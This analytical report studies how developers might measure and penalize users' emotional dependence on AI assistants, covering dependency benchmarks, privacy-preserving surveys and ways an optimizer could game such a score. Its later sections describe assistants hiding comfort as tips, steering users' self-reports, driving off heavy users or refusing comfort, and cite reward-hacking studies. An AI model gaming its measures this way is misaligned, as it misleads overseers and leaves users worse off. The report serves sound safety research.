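About four fifths of the improvement came from less coercion. The dependency score fell by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale, which I doubt any user would notice. Supportiveness didn't fall, which is encouraging, but dependency changed too little to show that an assistant can reduce it without becoming less supportive.

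Manir and Oates also trained a version of the model on pairs of better and worse replies, ranked by U, which is closer to what a share penalty would involve. This version gained 0.18 overall, and its dependency score was 2.299, practically the same as for the chosen replies.

Some gain was to be expected, because the same kind of automated rating both picked the replies and graded them. When the researchers removed the vulnerability component and picked the best of the remaining candidates, U fell to 0.03, well below the baseline. This is puzzling because the full system had chosen the vulnerability-adjusted reply only 17% of the time. To check the ratings, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14 and the baseline's in 10. If each choice were a coin toss, the new system would win at least 14 pairs about 27% of the time.

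The system rates dependency from the conversation and a short profile of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. The profile doesn't list the people in the user's life. Adding them would be a fairly small change to the software, and would let the developer raise the penalty on dependency for someone like Dan, or lower it if they think he needs the comfort more.

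### Testing under pressure

*CoMPASS*, from November 2026, tests how assistants respond when a user keeps pushing for a closer relationship. A language model plays one of four characters, including a recently widowed retiree and a student whose friends are busy. The character starts with an ordinary request, then increasingly treats the assistant as human, grows attached to it, depends on it, or does all three, even if the assistant objects. In a control condition, the character does none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026.

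Two language models, one of which also played the characters, graded every reply on seven signals, from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behavior). The signal closest to S is "social substitution validation", which means endorsing the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. Grok 4.1 Fast got the top score on another signal, taking over the user's decisions, for telling a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." If a user took this advice, the assistant's share of their first choices would be near 100%.

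With all three kinds of pressure at once, six of the eight models reinforced the behavior significantly more than in the control condition, according to the main grader. The two exceptions were Claude models. Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies, which suggests that training choices affect this behavior and that developers could change those choices.

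The two graders ranked the models almost identically, but their scores often differed. The main grader gave 52% of replies a 0, while the other gave a 0 to only 9%. The worst model was 7.1 times as reinforcing as the best by the main grader's scores, but 2.4 times by the other's. The graders agreed on whether an effect was significant in only 78 of 128 comparisons. These differences may be tolerable in a benchmark that ranks models, but a training signal has to distinguish between individual replies. Agreement was especially low on social substitution, where the correlation was 0.49, just under the minimum of 0.5 that the researchers had set using pilot data.

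The scale would also need changing before anyone used it as a penalty. On the signals related to dependency, graders give routine empathy toward a distressed user a 1 rather than a 0. This makes sense in a benchmark because it reserves higher scores for replies that go beyond empathy, but in training it would penalize the assistant for routine empathy. Penalizing only scores above 1 would fix that.

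Twelve turns are few compared with the months of daily use in the cases of serious harm that prompted the benchmark. In a single 36-turn trial conversation, one Grok model ended up supporting the user's choice to live entirely for the model.

### What developers publish

OpenAI has published the most detailed tests of emotional reliance. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concerning pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to what S is meant to detect. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The share of users measures something different from the much larger share of American internet users, roughly 9%, who discuss their feelings with AI. Message-based estimates can also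 miss people who confide only in the AI, because their messages may not show it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for output that breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged the updated GPT-5 compliant with the company's guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50% for the earlier version. Clinicians who reviewed replies about mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no undisputed standard for a grader to match.

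OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The assistant answers that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and then asks why talking to it feels easier. The reply is kind and sensible, but the question also invites the user to keep talking to the assistant.

Later tests use simulated users who react to what the model writes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the score is the percentage of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. Four successive models scored 97.6%, 99.2%, 99.5% and 96.3%. The drop to 96.3% was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments.

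Measurements from real use are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the online estimates have wide error bars because bad replies are rare and the trial groups are small. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult test conversations but better in early online measurements, so a developer who used only one of these measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

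OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18 and reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The company trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or foster dependency.

Anthropic's published tests put more weight on other risks. The company's *Protecting well-being of users* gives detailed results for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the mental health chapter in one of its system cards has two headings, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating.

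Conversation scores can catch harmful remarks that S misses. If the assistant tells Maya that her family doesn't understand her, a grader can flag the message that night, while the assistant's share of her support network might not change for months, or ever if she ignores the remark. Conversation scores also take little enough compute to use on every reply in training.

But they contain neither A nor H. A grader that reads one conversation at a time can't tell whether a conversation is Maya's second this month or her two hundredth. *From Reliance to Overreliance* notes that earlier work on classifying emotional states from transcripts didn't examine how patterns develop across sessions. Linking a user's conversations would supply A, but H would still be missing. Dan could have 20 conversations in a month, and in each one the assistant could warmly suggest that he ring his brother. The grader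 would pass all 20, but if he never rang, the assistant's share would still be 100%.

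## Can human support be estimated without surveillance?

To estimate H, the support Maya gets from other people, the developer could collect her text messages, call history, contacts and location from her phone. It could also search her chats with the assistant for mentions of her sister and guess how often the two talk. Both would be surveillance, which here means collecting or inferring information about someone's relationships from material they produced for another purpose.

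Inferring relationships from chats can be a problem even though the company already has the chats. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use what they remember, distinguishes keeping information from having permission to use it in a particular way. It draws on Helen Nissenbaum's account of contextual integrity, in which the norms of a setting determine where information may properly go. Maya told the assistant about her sister because she wanted comfort, not so that the company could estimate H. Asking her directly isn't surveillance by this definition, as long as she knows what the answer is for and can refuse without losing anything.

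Surveillance wouldn't measure H very well either. Maya's call history might show twelve calls to her sister, but not which ones comforted her. Her texts wouldn't include what her friend said over lunch. Her location data might show that she spent three hours at the friend's apartment, but not whether she was crying or watching football. To count comforting occasions from this data, the company would have to look even more closely at what people said.

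### The people who never agreed

Even if Maya agrees to share her own information, her sister hasn't agreed to share hers. A company that reads Maya's messages also reads her sister's replies. If it searches Maya's chats with the assistant instead, it may still learn that her sister drinks too much or is thinking of leaving her husband.

Even a careful questionnaire can collect a lot of information about people who aren't taking part. *Caregiver Networks of Older Adults With Alzheimer Disease* (Wolff, Joblin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people with memory loss and their caregivers name everyone who provides care or support. The interviewer records each named caregiver's age, occupation, race, sexual orientation and marital status, among other things, and asks which caregivers are in conflict with each other or with the person they look after. The researchers note that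 studies of this kind routinely use participants' "second-hand perceptions", particularly when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impossible.

That is a reasonable defense for a study with an ethics board and 200 networks. It is weaker for a company with millions of users, partly because S doesn't require any of these details. The formula depends on how much comfort came from people, not on who they are.

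### A short question

The least intrusive option is to ask users how many confidants they have, without asking for names. Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the Character.AI study behind Stanford HAI's report on vulnerable users. They asked 1,131 American users how many relatives, how many friends and how many chatbots they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. If Maya answered "three or four" relatives, "two" friends and "one" chatbot, the assistant would be one of six or seven confidants, or 14% to 17% of the total.

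Judging by the study's averages, a typical participant had about four human confidants and two chatbots, for an AI share of about a third. This figure is rough, since people answered in ranges, and the researchers accepted only those who had used at least three chatbots.

Maya could answer these questions in a few seconds without revealing anything about her sister. But they count confidants rather than occasions, and her answers depend on her memory and how she interprets the words. When the researchers asked participants for their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% used terms like "friend" or "companion" when describing the relationship in their own words.

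Where the question appears also matters, because Maya may say more while the assistant is comforting her than she would elsewhere. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy during such conversations.

Other companies may also see what she types. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data the chatbots sent to third parties. Three chatbots' policies listed some outside companies but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that was receiving readable conversation text. A form outside the chat, without trackers like Clarity, would be safer.

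### A map that stays on the phone

A map could hold much more detail if the details stayed on the user's phone. Maya would list the people who comfort her under initials or nicknames, and mark each occasion when one of them helped. Her phone would count the assistant's 16 occasions from her chat history, calculate S and send the company only the result, 40%.

In *Students under lockdown*, Elmer, Mepham and Stadtfeld (2020) asked Swiss students to list up to ten important people under pseudonyms they would recognize. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each person gave them emotional support. Follow-up questions work with pseudonyms because only the student needs to know who each one refers to.

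For questions about fellow students, the same survey used real names from a list of everyone in the program, so the researchers could check how often two students named each other. With pseudonyms, nobody can compare Maya's account with her sister's.

Pseudonyms also hide less than they seem to. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names. She bought a voter list for $20, and only one person on it matched his sex, birth date and zip code. An entry like "S., sister, 34, nurse in Tucson" might be about as easy to trace, so the map itself should never leave the phone.

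Even if the phone sends only the ratio, the company can calculate H, because it already knows A. The formula is H = A(1 − S)/S, which for Maya gives 16 × 0.6/0.4 = 24. The company therefore learns exactly how often people comforted Maya, though not who they were, and it can tell from Dan's 100% that nobody comforted him. A range would reveal less. If the phone reports only that Maya's share is between 25% and 50%, H could be anywhere from 16 to 48.

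The map is also a chore to keep up to date, and the company can't verify it. Anyone who can unlock Maya's phone can read it, which could be dangerous if she has a controlling partner.

### Donated chats

Researchers outside the company can measure A from chats that users donate. In the Character.AI study, 237 participants donated 4,664 sessions. A browser extension saved each participant's conversations to a file on their own computer, where they could review it and remove anything sensitive before uploading it to the university's servers. A language model running on the researchers' own hardware summarized each session in up to two sentences, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the summaries by type of use. Human checkers agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications.

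The export and redaction happened on the user's device, but the researchers still received the conversations, which could be very personal. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. A stricter version would also run the classifier on the user's device and send only the number of supportive sessions. The model that wrote the summaries has 70 billion parameters, too many for most phones, so this would probably require a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

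Those sessions are hard to count because people also role-play. In one example of emotional support from the study's supplement, the user wants the strength to carry on their legacy and handle their role in an ongoing conflict. This could easily be a fictional character's problem. If software counts role-play as comfort, A will be too high.

Chats contain very little of H, whoever processes them, which is why the researchers needed the survey questions about friends and relatives as well.

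### Panels outside the product

A survey panel can ask its questions outside the product. The Stanford-led team recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so participants didn't have to tell Character.AI about their friends. A panel can also follow people over time, as Folk and Dunn did for a year. The developer would see only the averages.

Averages can also leak information if the group is small. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires someone and announces $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000. Similarly, if 25 panel members have an average S of 30% and the average rises to 32.7% when Dan joins, his share must be about 100%.

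Panel data also can't be linked to the company's records, so participants have to estimate A from memory or donate their chats. People who take paid surveys may not be typical users. The Character.AI researchers couldn't tell whether the platform had changed its moderation or design during the two years their data covered. If S rose over such a period, data from an outside panel might not show which version of the assistant was responsible.

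### Answers with noise in them

The company can also ask its own users without learning anyone's true answer for certain. Warner proposed this in *Randomized Response* (1965) for interviews in which people might refuse to answer or lie. In one version, the respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight, then answers truthfully or falsely depending on where it stops. The interviewer knows how often the spinner calls for a false answer, but not whether it did for this respondent.

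Suppose a phone asks its owner, "In the past month, did you get comfort from the assistant more often than from people?" The true answer is yes if S is above 50%, so it is yes for Dan and no for Maya. The phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. It could do this with two coin flips. If the first lands tails, it sends the true answer. If the first lands heads, it flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

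Let p be the proportion of users whose true answer is yes. The company will receive "yes" from three quarters of these users and from one quarter of everyone else:

observed = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − 0.25) / 0.5

If 3,250 of 10,000 phones send "yes", the observed proportion is 32.5% and p is 15%. On average, the answers would break down like this:

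| True answer | Users | Phone sends "yes" | Phone sends "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,500 | 1,125 | 375 |
| No | 8,500 | 2,125 | 6,375 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,250 | 6,750 |

The company now has a good estimate of how many people are in Dan's position, but it knows little about Dan. Of the 3,250 "yes" answers, only 1,125 came from users whose share is above 50%. If Dan's phone sends "yes", the probability that his share is above 50% rises from 15% to 35%. If it sends "no", the probability drops to about 6%.

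Differential privacy gives a precise measure of this protection. Under local differential privacy, each person's data is randomized before anyone else receives it, and a parameter called epsilon (ε) limits how much the true answer can affect the message. Any message can be at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. Here a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes (0.75 against 0.25), and a "no" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is no. So e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the same result for these probabilities. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at ε = 0 no one can learn anything about the user from the message.

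The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 users and a true proportion of 50%, where the margin of error is widest, the 95% margin is about 2 percentage points, compared with 1 point if every phone sent its true answer. At 15%, the margins are 1.8 and 0.7 points. Warner calculated that a survey with these probabilities needs about 400 people to be as precise as an ordinary survey of 100, if everyone in both surveys cooperates. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) cites a result that this scheme gets the most information possible from a yes-or-no question at a given ε, so a more sophisticated scheme wouldn't help.

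Estimates are least precise for small groups. For 200 users in one age group or language, the margin of error would be about 13 points, too wide for most purposes.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. If Dan's true answer is yes all year and his phone adds new noise every month, it will typically send about nine yeses and three noes. Each yes triples the odds that his share is above 50%, and each no divides them by three, so the year's answers multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise the probability from 15% to over 99%. His phone could instead choose a noisy answer once and repeat it until his true answer changes, but then a change in the answer it sends might reveal that something in his life had changed.

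Asking for more detail also weakens the privacy guarantee. Warner suggested estimating a distribution with five categories by asking about each one separately, which a developer could do for shares of 0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on. Moving from one category to another changes two of the five true answers, so ε doubles to about 2.2.

People in Warner's interviews could see the spinner, but Maya would have to trust the company's software to flip the coins fairly and not secretly record her true answer. Publishing the code would help, although few users would read it.

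She could also send her true answer and trust the company to add noise only to the published total. This is the central version of differential privacy, and it is much more accurate. At the same ε, the company would change the count of 1,500 by only about one person on average. But the company would have a list of users who say they get most of their comfort from its product, which the local version avoids.

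Noisy answers work at scale. Google's Chrome browser has used a version of randomized response to detect security problems, according to *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018). Survey researchers have been slower to adopt the method. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications half a century after Warner proposed it.

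### Why noisy answers can't set one person's penalty

If the developer penalized the assistant whenever a user's phone sent "yes", the penalty for any one user would depend heavily on a coin flip. About 65% of the users who triggered the penalty would have a share of 50% or less, and a quarter of the users above 50% wouldn't trigger it.

Making the phone tell the truth more often reduces these errors, but it also exposes the user. This table assumes 10,000 users, 15% of whom have a share above 50%:

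| Probability of a true answer | ε | 95% margin (points) | Chance that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 4.9 | 21% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 61% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.7 | 95% |

The last column measures both how fair an individual penalty would be and how much the company learns about the individual, so no setting lets a company penalize Dan accurately without learning about him. The margin for the whole population, however, is already fairly small at 75%.

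Training averages over many conversations, so noisy answers could still be of some use. The developer could apply the correction to each phone's message, scoring a "yes" as (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5 and a "no" as (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. Neither score is meaningful for one person, but the scores average 1 for people whose true answer is yes and 0 for the rest. If thousands of users receive one style of comfort and thousands receive another, the errors mostly cancel, and the developer can tell which style goes with fewer high shares. The developer still can't tell whether Maya should get a different reply from Dan.

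The phone could also use S locally without sending it. In federated learning, each device uses its own data to compute a change to the model, and sends only that update. Dan's penalty could then be accurate without the number itself leaving his phone. However, Fioretto and colleagues point out that such updates often contain enough information to reconstruct the original data, so the developer would also have to add noise to the updates.

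### Comparing two versions of the assistant

Developers don't need to map anyone's network to find out whether a new version of an assistant changes H. They can randomly give half of a group of users the new version and the rest the old one, then ask everyone the same question. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is probably the reason.

Suppose a new version more actively encourages people to call someone they trust. The developer assigns 10,000 users to each version and asks, "Did a person comfort you in the past week?", with the same noise as before. If 56% of phones in the old group and 58% in the new group send "yes", the corrected figures are 62% and 66%. The new version raised the proportion of users comforted by a person by 4 percentage points, give or take 2.7.

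A developer could also ask for the number of occasions, which is closer to H. People forget some, but that matters less in a comparison. If everyone forgets a third, a rise from 24 occasions to 27 will show up as a rise from 16 to 18, which understates the change but keeps its direction and percentage correct.

This design needs about 67,000 noisy answers in each group to measure a change with a margin of 1 percentage point when the true proportion is around 15%, compared with about 10,000 exact answers. The comparison is also biased if the two versions lead different kinds of people to respond. If a colder version drives away people like Dan, the remaining users will have more human support on average, even though the assistant hasn't brought anyone closer to their family.

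The Character.AI researchers also call for experiments, such as randomly assigning people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else. A company could randomize much more easily than the researchers could, because it decides which version each user gets.

### Who declines to answer

Only 21% of the participants in that study donated their chats, despite a $20 bonus on top of the $4 they received for the survey. The supplement compares them with those who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, to have used the platform for a long time and to find it easy to confide in chatbots. People with higher well-being donated less often. So did heavier users, whose odds of donating fell by 43% for each additional point on the study's scale of intensity. (A sentence in the supplement says that donors used chatbots more intensively, but the regression table and its caption both show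 the opposite.)

These differences bias estimates of S in opposite directions. The sample has too few heavy users, which makes A look too low, but too many people who confide easily, which makes A look too high. Donors didn't have clearly more or fewer human confidants than other participants. They also chose which conversations to share, so even the heavy users among them may have withheld the most revealing ones.

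The researchers used a statistical model to correct for who donated. Its equation for predicting donation included age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. It omitted intensity, willingness to confide and well-being, although all three were related to donating.

*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes that whether people skip a sensitive question is likely to be correlated with the answer they would have given. Suppose 15% of users get most of their comfort from the assistant, and only 30% of them answer the question, compared with 60% of everyone else. The survey estimate will then be 8%. A larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number, and adding noise doesn't correct for people who never answered.

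More of them might answer, and answer honestly, if noise were added to their responses. If everyone responds to a direct question but a fifth of the people in Dan's position deny it, the estimate is 12% instead of 15%. That 3-point error is larger than the 1.8-point margin from noise, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Warner made the same comparison but left open how far people would cooperate, calling it mainly an empirical question. An explanation involving coin flips may not reassure someone who is embarrassed about relying on a chatbot.

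### Whether to ask at all

The best argument for asking is that the developer otherwise has to guess whether someone like Dan has anyone else to turn to. The developer also treats him better by asking than by inferring, because he can see the question, correct it or ignore it.

Some people won't want to be asked how much support they have. *Before Bringing It Up* found in interviews that users had different expectations about being asked and wanted companions to respect topics they had closed. For someone whose husband has just died, a monthly question about how many people comforted her could be painful. The answers would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to exploit lonely people. A company that depends on subscriptions could use them to identify users who have nobody else and are therefore least likely to cancel. Scammers would want a list of those users too.

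The strength of these objections depends on how many people the developer asks and how it uses their answers. To evaluate a model, it could ask 10,000 randomly chosen users once, outside the chat, let them easily skip the question, and add random noise to their answers. In a service with 100 million users, 99.99% would never see the question. A penalty based on the assistant's share of each user's support network would require asking all 100 million repeatedly, with too little noise to protect them. The case for asking is much weaker for such a penalty, especially since the people who decline to answer may be the ones it is meant to help.

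## How could an optimizer lower the measured share without lowering reliance?

Suppose the developer has solved the privacy problem and gets a monthly estimate of S for every user. Training then favors any behavior that lowers the estimate, including behavior that leaves Maya relying on the assistant as much as before. The estimate depends on how the software counts comforting conversations, what Maya says about the people in her life, and which users the developer includes in the average, all of which the assistant can influence.

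None of this requires intent. Suppose Maya writes that her father has a scan tomorrow and she can't sleep. During training, the assistant produces eight possible replies, all about equally comforting, and the developer scores each by how much it should add to A. One reply happens to offer comfort as a list of tips, so the counting software classifies it as advice and the penalty is smaller. Training then makes similar replies slightly more likely. After thousands of rounds, the assistant may comfort people mostly through tips, even if nobody at the company has noticed and the model has never reasoned about the penalty.

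*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about why this earns a reward. But some models act on beliefs about what earns a reward. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the automated grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and the other read the reverse. The difference between the copies' code shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. In saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3, this difference tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's deference to other authorities changed much less.

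These tests covered coding style and honesty, not comfort. Still, if a model like that had learned that the company penalizes emotional support, it could go beyond the habit of writing tips and deliberately write whatever it expected the counting software to miss.

### Comfort that goes uncounted

The assistant could write "Tip 1: Remind yourself that anyone would be frightened tonight" instead of "Anyone would be frightened tonight." Maya gets the same reassurance and comes back just as often, but if the software files half of her 16 occasions under advice, the measured share is 8/32, or 25%. A developer can't fix this by counting every list of tips as comfort, because sometimes Maya does want to know how to fall asleep.

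If the software counts conversations, the assistant can also lower A by having fewer, longer ones. It might invite Maya to save up her worries and discuss them in the evening. That could cut 16 conversations to 8, again giving a share of 25%, while she spends as much time confiding in it as before.

Definitions that work well in research can have gaps that matter once someone trains on them. The rubric for reliance in *Who's in Charge?* excludes role-play and fiction, which makes sense for a study of real dependency. But if a penalty used that rubric, an assistant could comfort Maya in the voice of a kindly innkeeper without being penalized.

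The assistant could also send Maya to another chatbot. If she takes 8 of her 16 troubles there and the developer counts it as an outside source, the first assistant's share is 8/40, or 20%. The share would be 25% if those 8 troubles were left out of the total. Maya still takes 16 troubles to chatbots and 24 to people. A company that owned both chatbots could report a lower share for each and keep all of her business.

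### Human support that didn't happen

H depends on what Maya remembers and what she calls support. Suppose a coworker says "hope your dad's okay" in the elevator, and that evening the assistant remarks on how supportive the coworker has been. If she counts 8 slight contacts like this in her monthly answer, H rises from 24 to 32 and the measured share falls to 16/48, or 33%, even though nobody has comforted her any more than before.

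But 33% would be correct if Maya had overlooked 8 occasions of real support, such as her friend's funny story over lunch. Prompting her memory can make the measure more or less accurate, and the developer can't tell which from the number alone.

The assistant could also influence Maya's answers just before she gives them. People name more confidants after questions that remind them of their family, so reminiscing with Maya about her sister at the end of each month might raise H without changing whom she relied on that month. More bluntly, the assistant might tell her how lucky she is to have so many people who care.

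An optimizer can also lower the measured share by influencing when the survey happens. In an ordinary week, Maya gets comfort 4 times from the assistant and 6 times from people, so the assistant's share is 40%. In a week when her sister visits, people might comfort her 12 times. The assistant still comforts her 4 times, but its share falls to 25%. Suppose the app surveys her after a conversation that mentions a friend or relative, because the question seems less abrupt then. If the assistant asks about her sister mainly during visits, the app is more likely to survey Maya in weeks when the share is low.

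A developer who skips the survey and grades transcripts has a similar problem. Under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?*, long emotional conversations don't count as reliance if the user "maintains other support systems". A grader with only the transcript would have to judge this from what Maya mentions. The assistant could get a better grade for the same hour of comfort by asking how her sister is, because Maya's answer could suggest that she has other support.

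Users may also game the measure. Suppose Dan notices that the assistant gets colder whenever he reports that nobody comforted him. If he falsely reports that other people comforted him 20 times, the assistant's measured share of his support drops from 100% to 50%, and he can confide in it as before.

### Users who leave

An optimizer could easily lower the average share by driving away the users with the highest shares. If Dan and Maya are the only users and Dan leaves because the assistant puts him off, the mean falls from 70% to Maya's 40%, although nobody has gained any support. The optimizer could also recruit people who barely use the assistant. If Dan stays but two new users join with shares of 6% each, the mean falls to 38%.

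*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in recommender systems, which can predict clicks more accurately if unpredictable users go elsewhere. The paper distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learning algorithm can detect. An algorithm that optimizes only its immediate score can't detect the incentive to drive users away, because the benefit comes later.

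To see what might reveal such an incentive, the researchers used a game in which a learner gains half a point by defecting but scores a full point less in the next round. Learners trained by a standard method on the current round's score almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. In large groups, many learners cooperated instead, partly because the outer loop compared scores over a longer period.

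In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users change faster. The researchers had programmed users to gradually leave when they saw articles that didn't interest them, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can speed up that change.

A company can unintentionally create an outer loop by trying several versions of the assistant and keeping the one whose users have the lowest average share. Training gives tonight's reply no credit if Dan leaves next month, but the company may well choose the version that drove him away.

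### Turning people away

Reliance can also fall for a bad reason, such as the assistant refusing to comfort the user. Suppose it turns Maya away 12 times in a month and no one else steps in. It comforts her 4 times and people comfort her 24 times, so its share is 4/28, or 14%. The count is accurate, and Maya probably does turn to the assistant less readily after so many refusals. But she gets comfort 28 times that month instead of 40.

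If her sister and her friend had taken on all 12 troubles, the share would be 4/40, or 10%. Leaving her without support for them therefore lowers the share by 26 points, compared with 30 for a full transfer to people. The difference shrinks as the assistant withholds more, and if it turns her away all 16 times, S is 0% whether other people take on all of those troubles or none.

A measured share of 25% could mean that the assistant turned Maya away 8 times, or that it comforted her 16 times and disguised the comfort as advice 8 of those times. The penalty is the same in both cases, even though she is worse off in the first and no less reliant in the second.

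*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) shows that an unpleasant assistant can get a low dependence score. The researchers simulated students who consulted an AI and varied the instructions for how it should respond. When the AI blamed students, redirected them to reality or offered solutions, dependence on it ended at or below the level in classrooms without AI, in all or most cases. When it affirmed, incited or just listened, dependence ended far higher. A penalty on dependence alone would therefore give a developer little reason to prefer an AI that offers solutions to one that blames users.

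In the simulation, students with a listening AI also ended up more stressed and less happy than those without AI, so it doesn't show that the students needed a listener. The simulation also tends to reinforce dependence once it appears. A student whose dependence is above a set level sends a message saying they feel calmest when chatting with the AI, and the model that evaluates the exchange may then raise the student's dependence again.

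Training can also teach a model to give up early. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a game that required crossing an island to reach a goal and deducted a point for every step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game and lost them fewer points than wandering around. The researchers think these models mistook the water for the goal. An assistant that loses points for every comforting exchange might similarly learn to end conversations as soon as someone gets upset.

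### Which routes pay most when the share is high?

The effect of each route depends on how much human support the user already has. Take a third hypothetical user, Rosa, who gets comfort 16 times from the assistant and 4 times from people, for a share of 80%. This table shows what happens to three users' measured shares when 8 occasions change:

| Change | Maya (starts at 40%) | Rosa (starts at 80%) | Dan (starts at 100%) |
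|---|---|---|---|
| 8 comforting exchanges go uncounted | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| The assistant turns the user away 8 times, and nobody steps in | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| The user reports 8 slight contacts as support | 33% | 57% | 71% |
| 8 occasions move to an AI that counts as an outside source | 20% | 40% | 60% |

For Maya, hiding comfort lowers the share about twice as much as exaggerating her human support. For Rosa, exaggerating lowers it more, because the share is more sensitive to H than to A once it is above 50%. For Dan, hiding or withholding comfort still doesn't change the share, while even one invented contact lowers it by almost 5 points.

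The formula counts invented support the same as real support. Dan can invent an occasion of support just by describing his week differently, whereas a real one requires him to call his brother and his brother to be kind. This weakens the case for a 50% threshold, which was meant to apply the penalty only where adding human support lowers the share more than withholding comfort does.

Moving people to another AI gives the optimizer the highest reward in all three cases, so the developer has to decide early whether other chatbots count as outside support.

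### What models learn from a flawed score

No published experiment has tested a penalty on an assistant's share of support. But researchers have trained models on other flawed scores and compared what the models learned with what the designers wanted.

In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, Boat Race, a model earns points for entering arrow tiles around a track, and a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible scores rose to about 22, while their hidden scores ended near 0 out of a maximum of around 50. The untrained models showed no such gap. The researchers say the models found this strategy so quickly that they never tried a full lap, which left training with nothing better to reinforce.

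Çağatan and Zhao used Tomato Watering only to test existing models. In it, the player can water tomatoes or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini had a visible score of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with using the bucket. An assistant that leads Maya to report the elevator remark as comfort does something similar, because it changes the measurement without changing her life.

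A developer can't assume that a way of dodging the count is safe to ignore because the assistant rarely uses it now, since training can make rare behavior common. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving a model with 1 billion parameters writing tasks and a hidden reward for using a particular word. The word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the model's stories about an ancient forest before training and in 47.7% after 100 training steps, though no one had told the model to use it.

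The difficulty of the official task also affected how quickly the trick spread. When the model got partial credit for each writing requirement it met, the hidden word reached half of all outputs in 58 steps. When it got credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, this took 38 steps. The trick also spread faster when the task was too easy, because in both cases the model could earn little more reward by doing the task itself. Dan's situation resembles the nearly impossible task. If no reply ever leads a person to comfort him, the only replies that lower the assistant's measured share of his support are those that game the measure.

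Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which flaws a model exploits first. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using an AI judge and gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for its own answer. They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The researchers suspect that the feature in the other two cases was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

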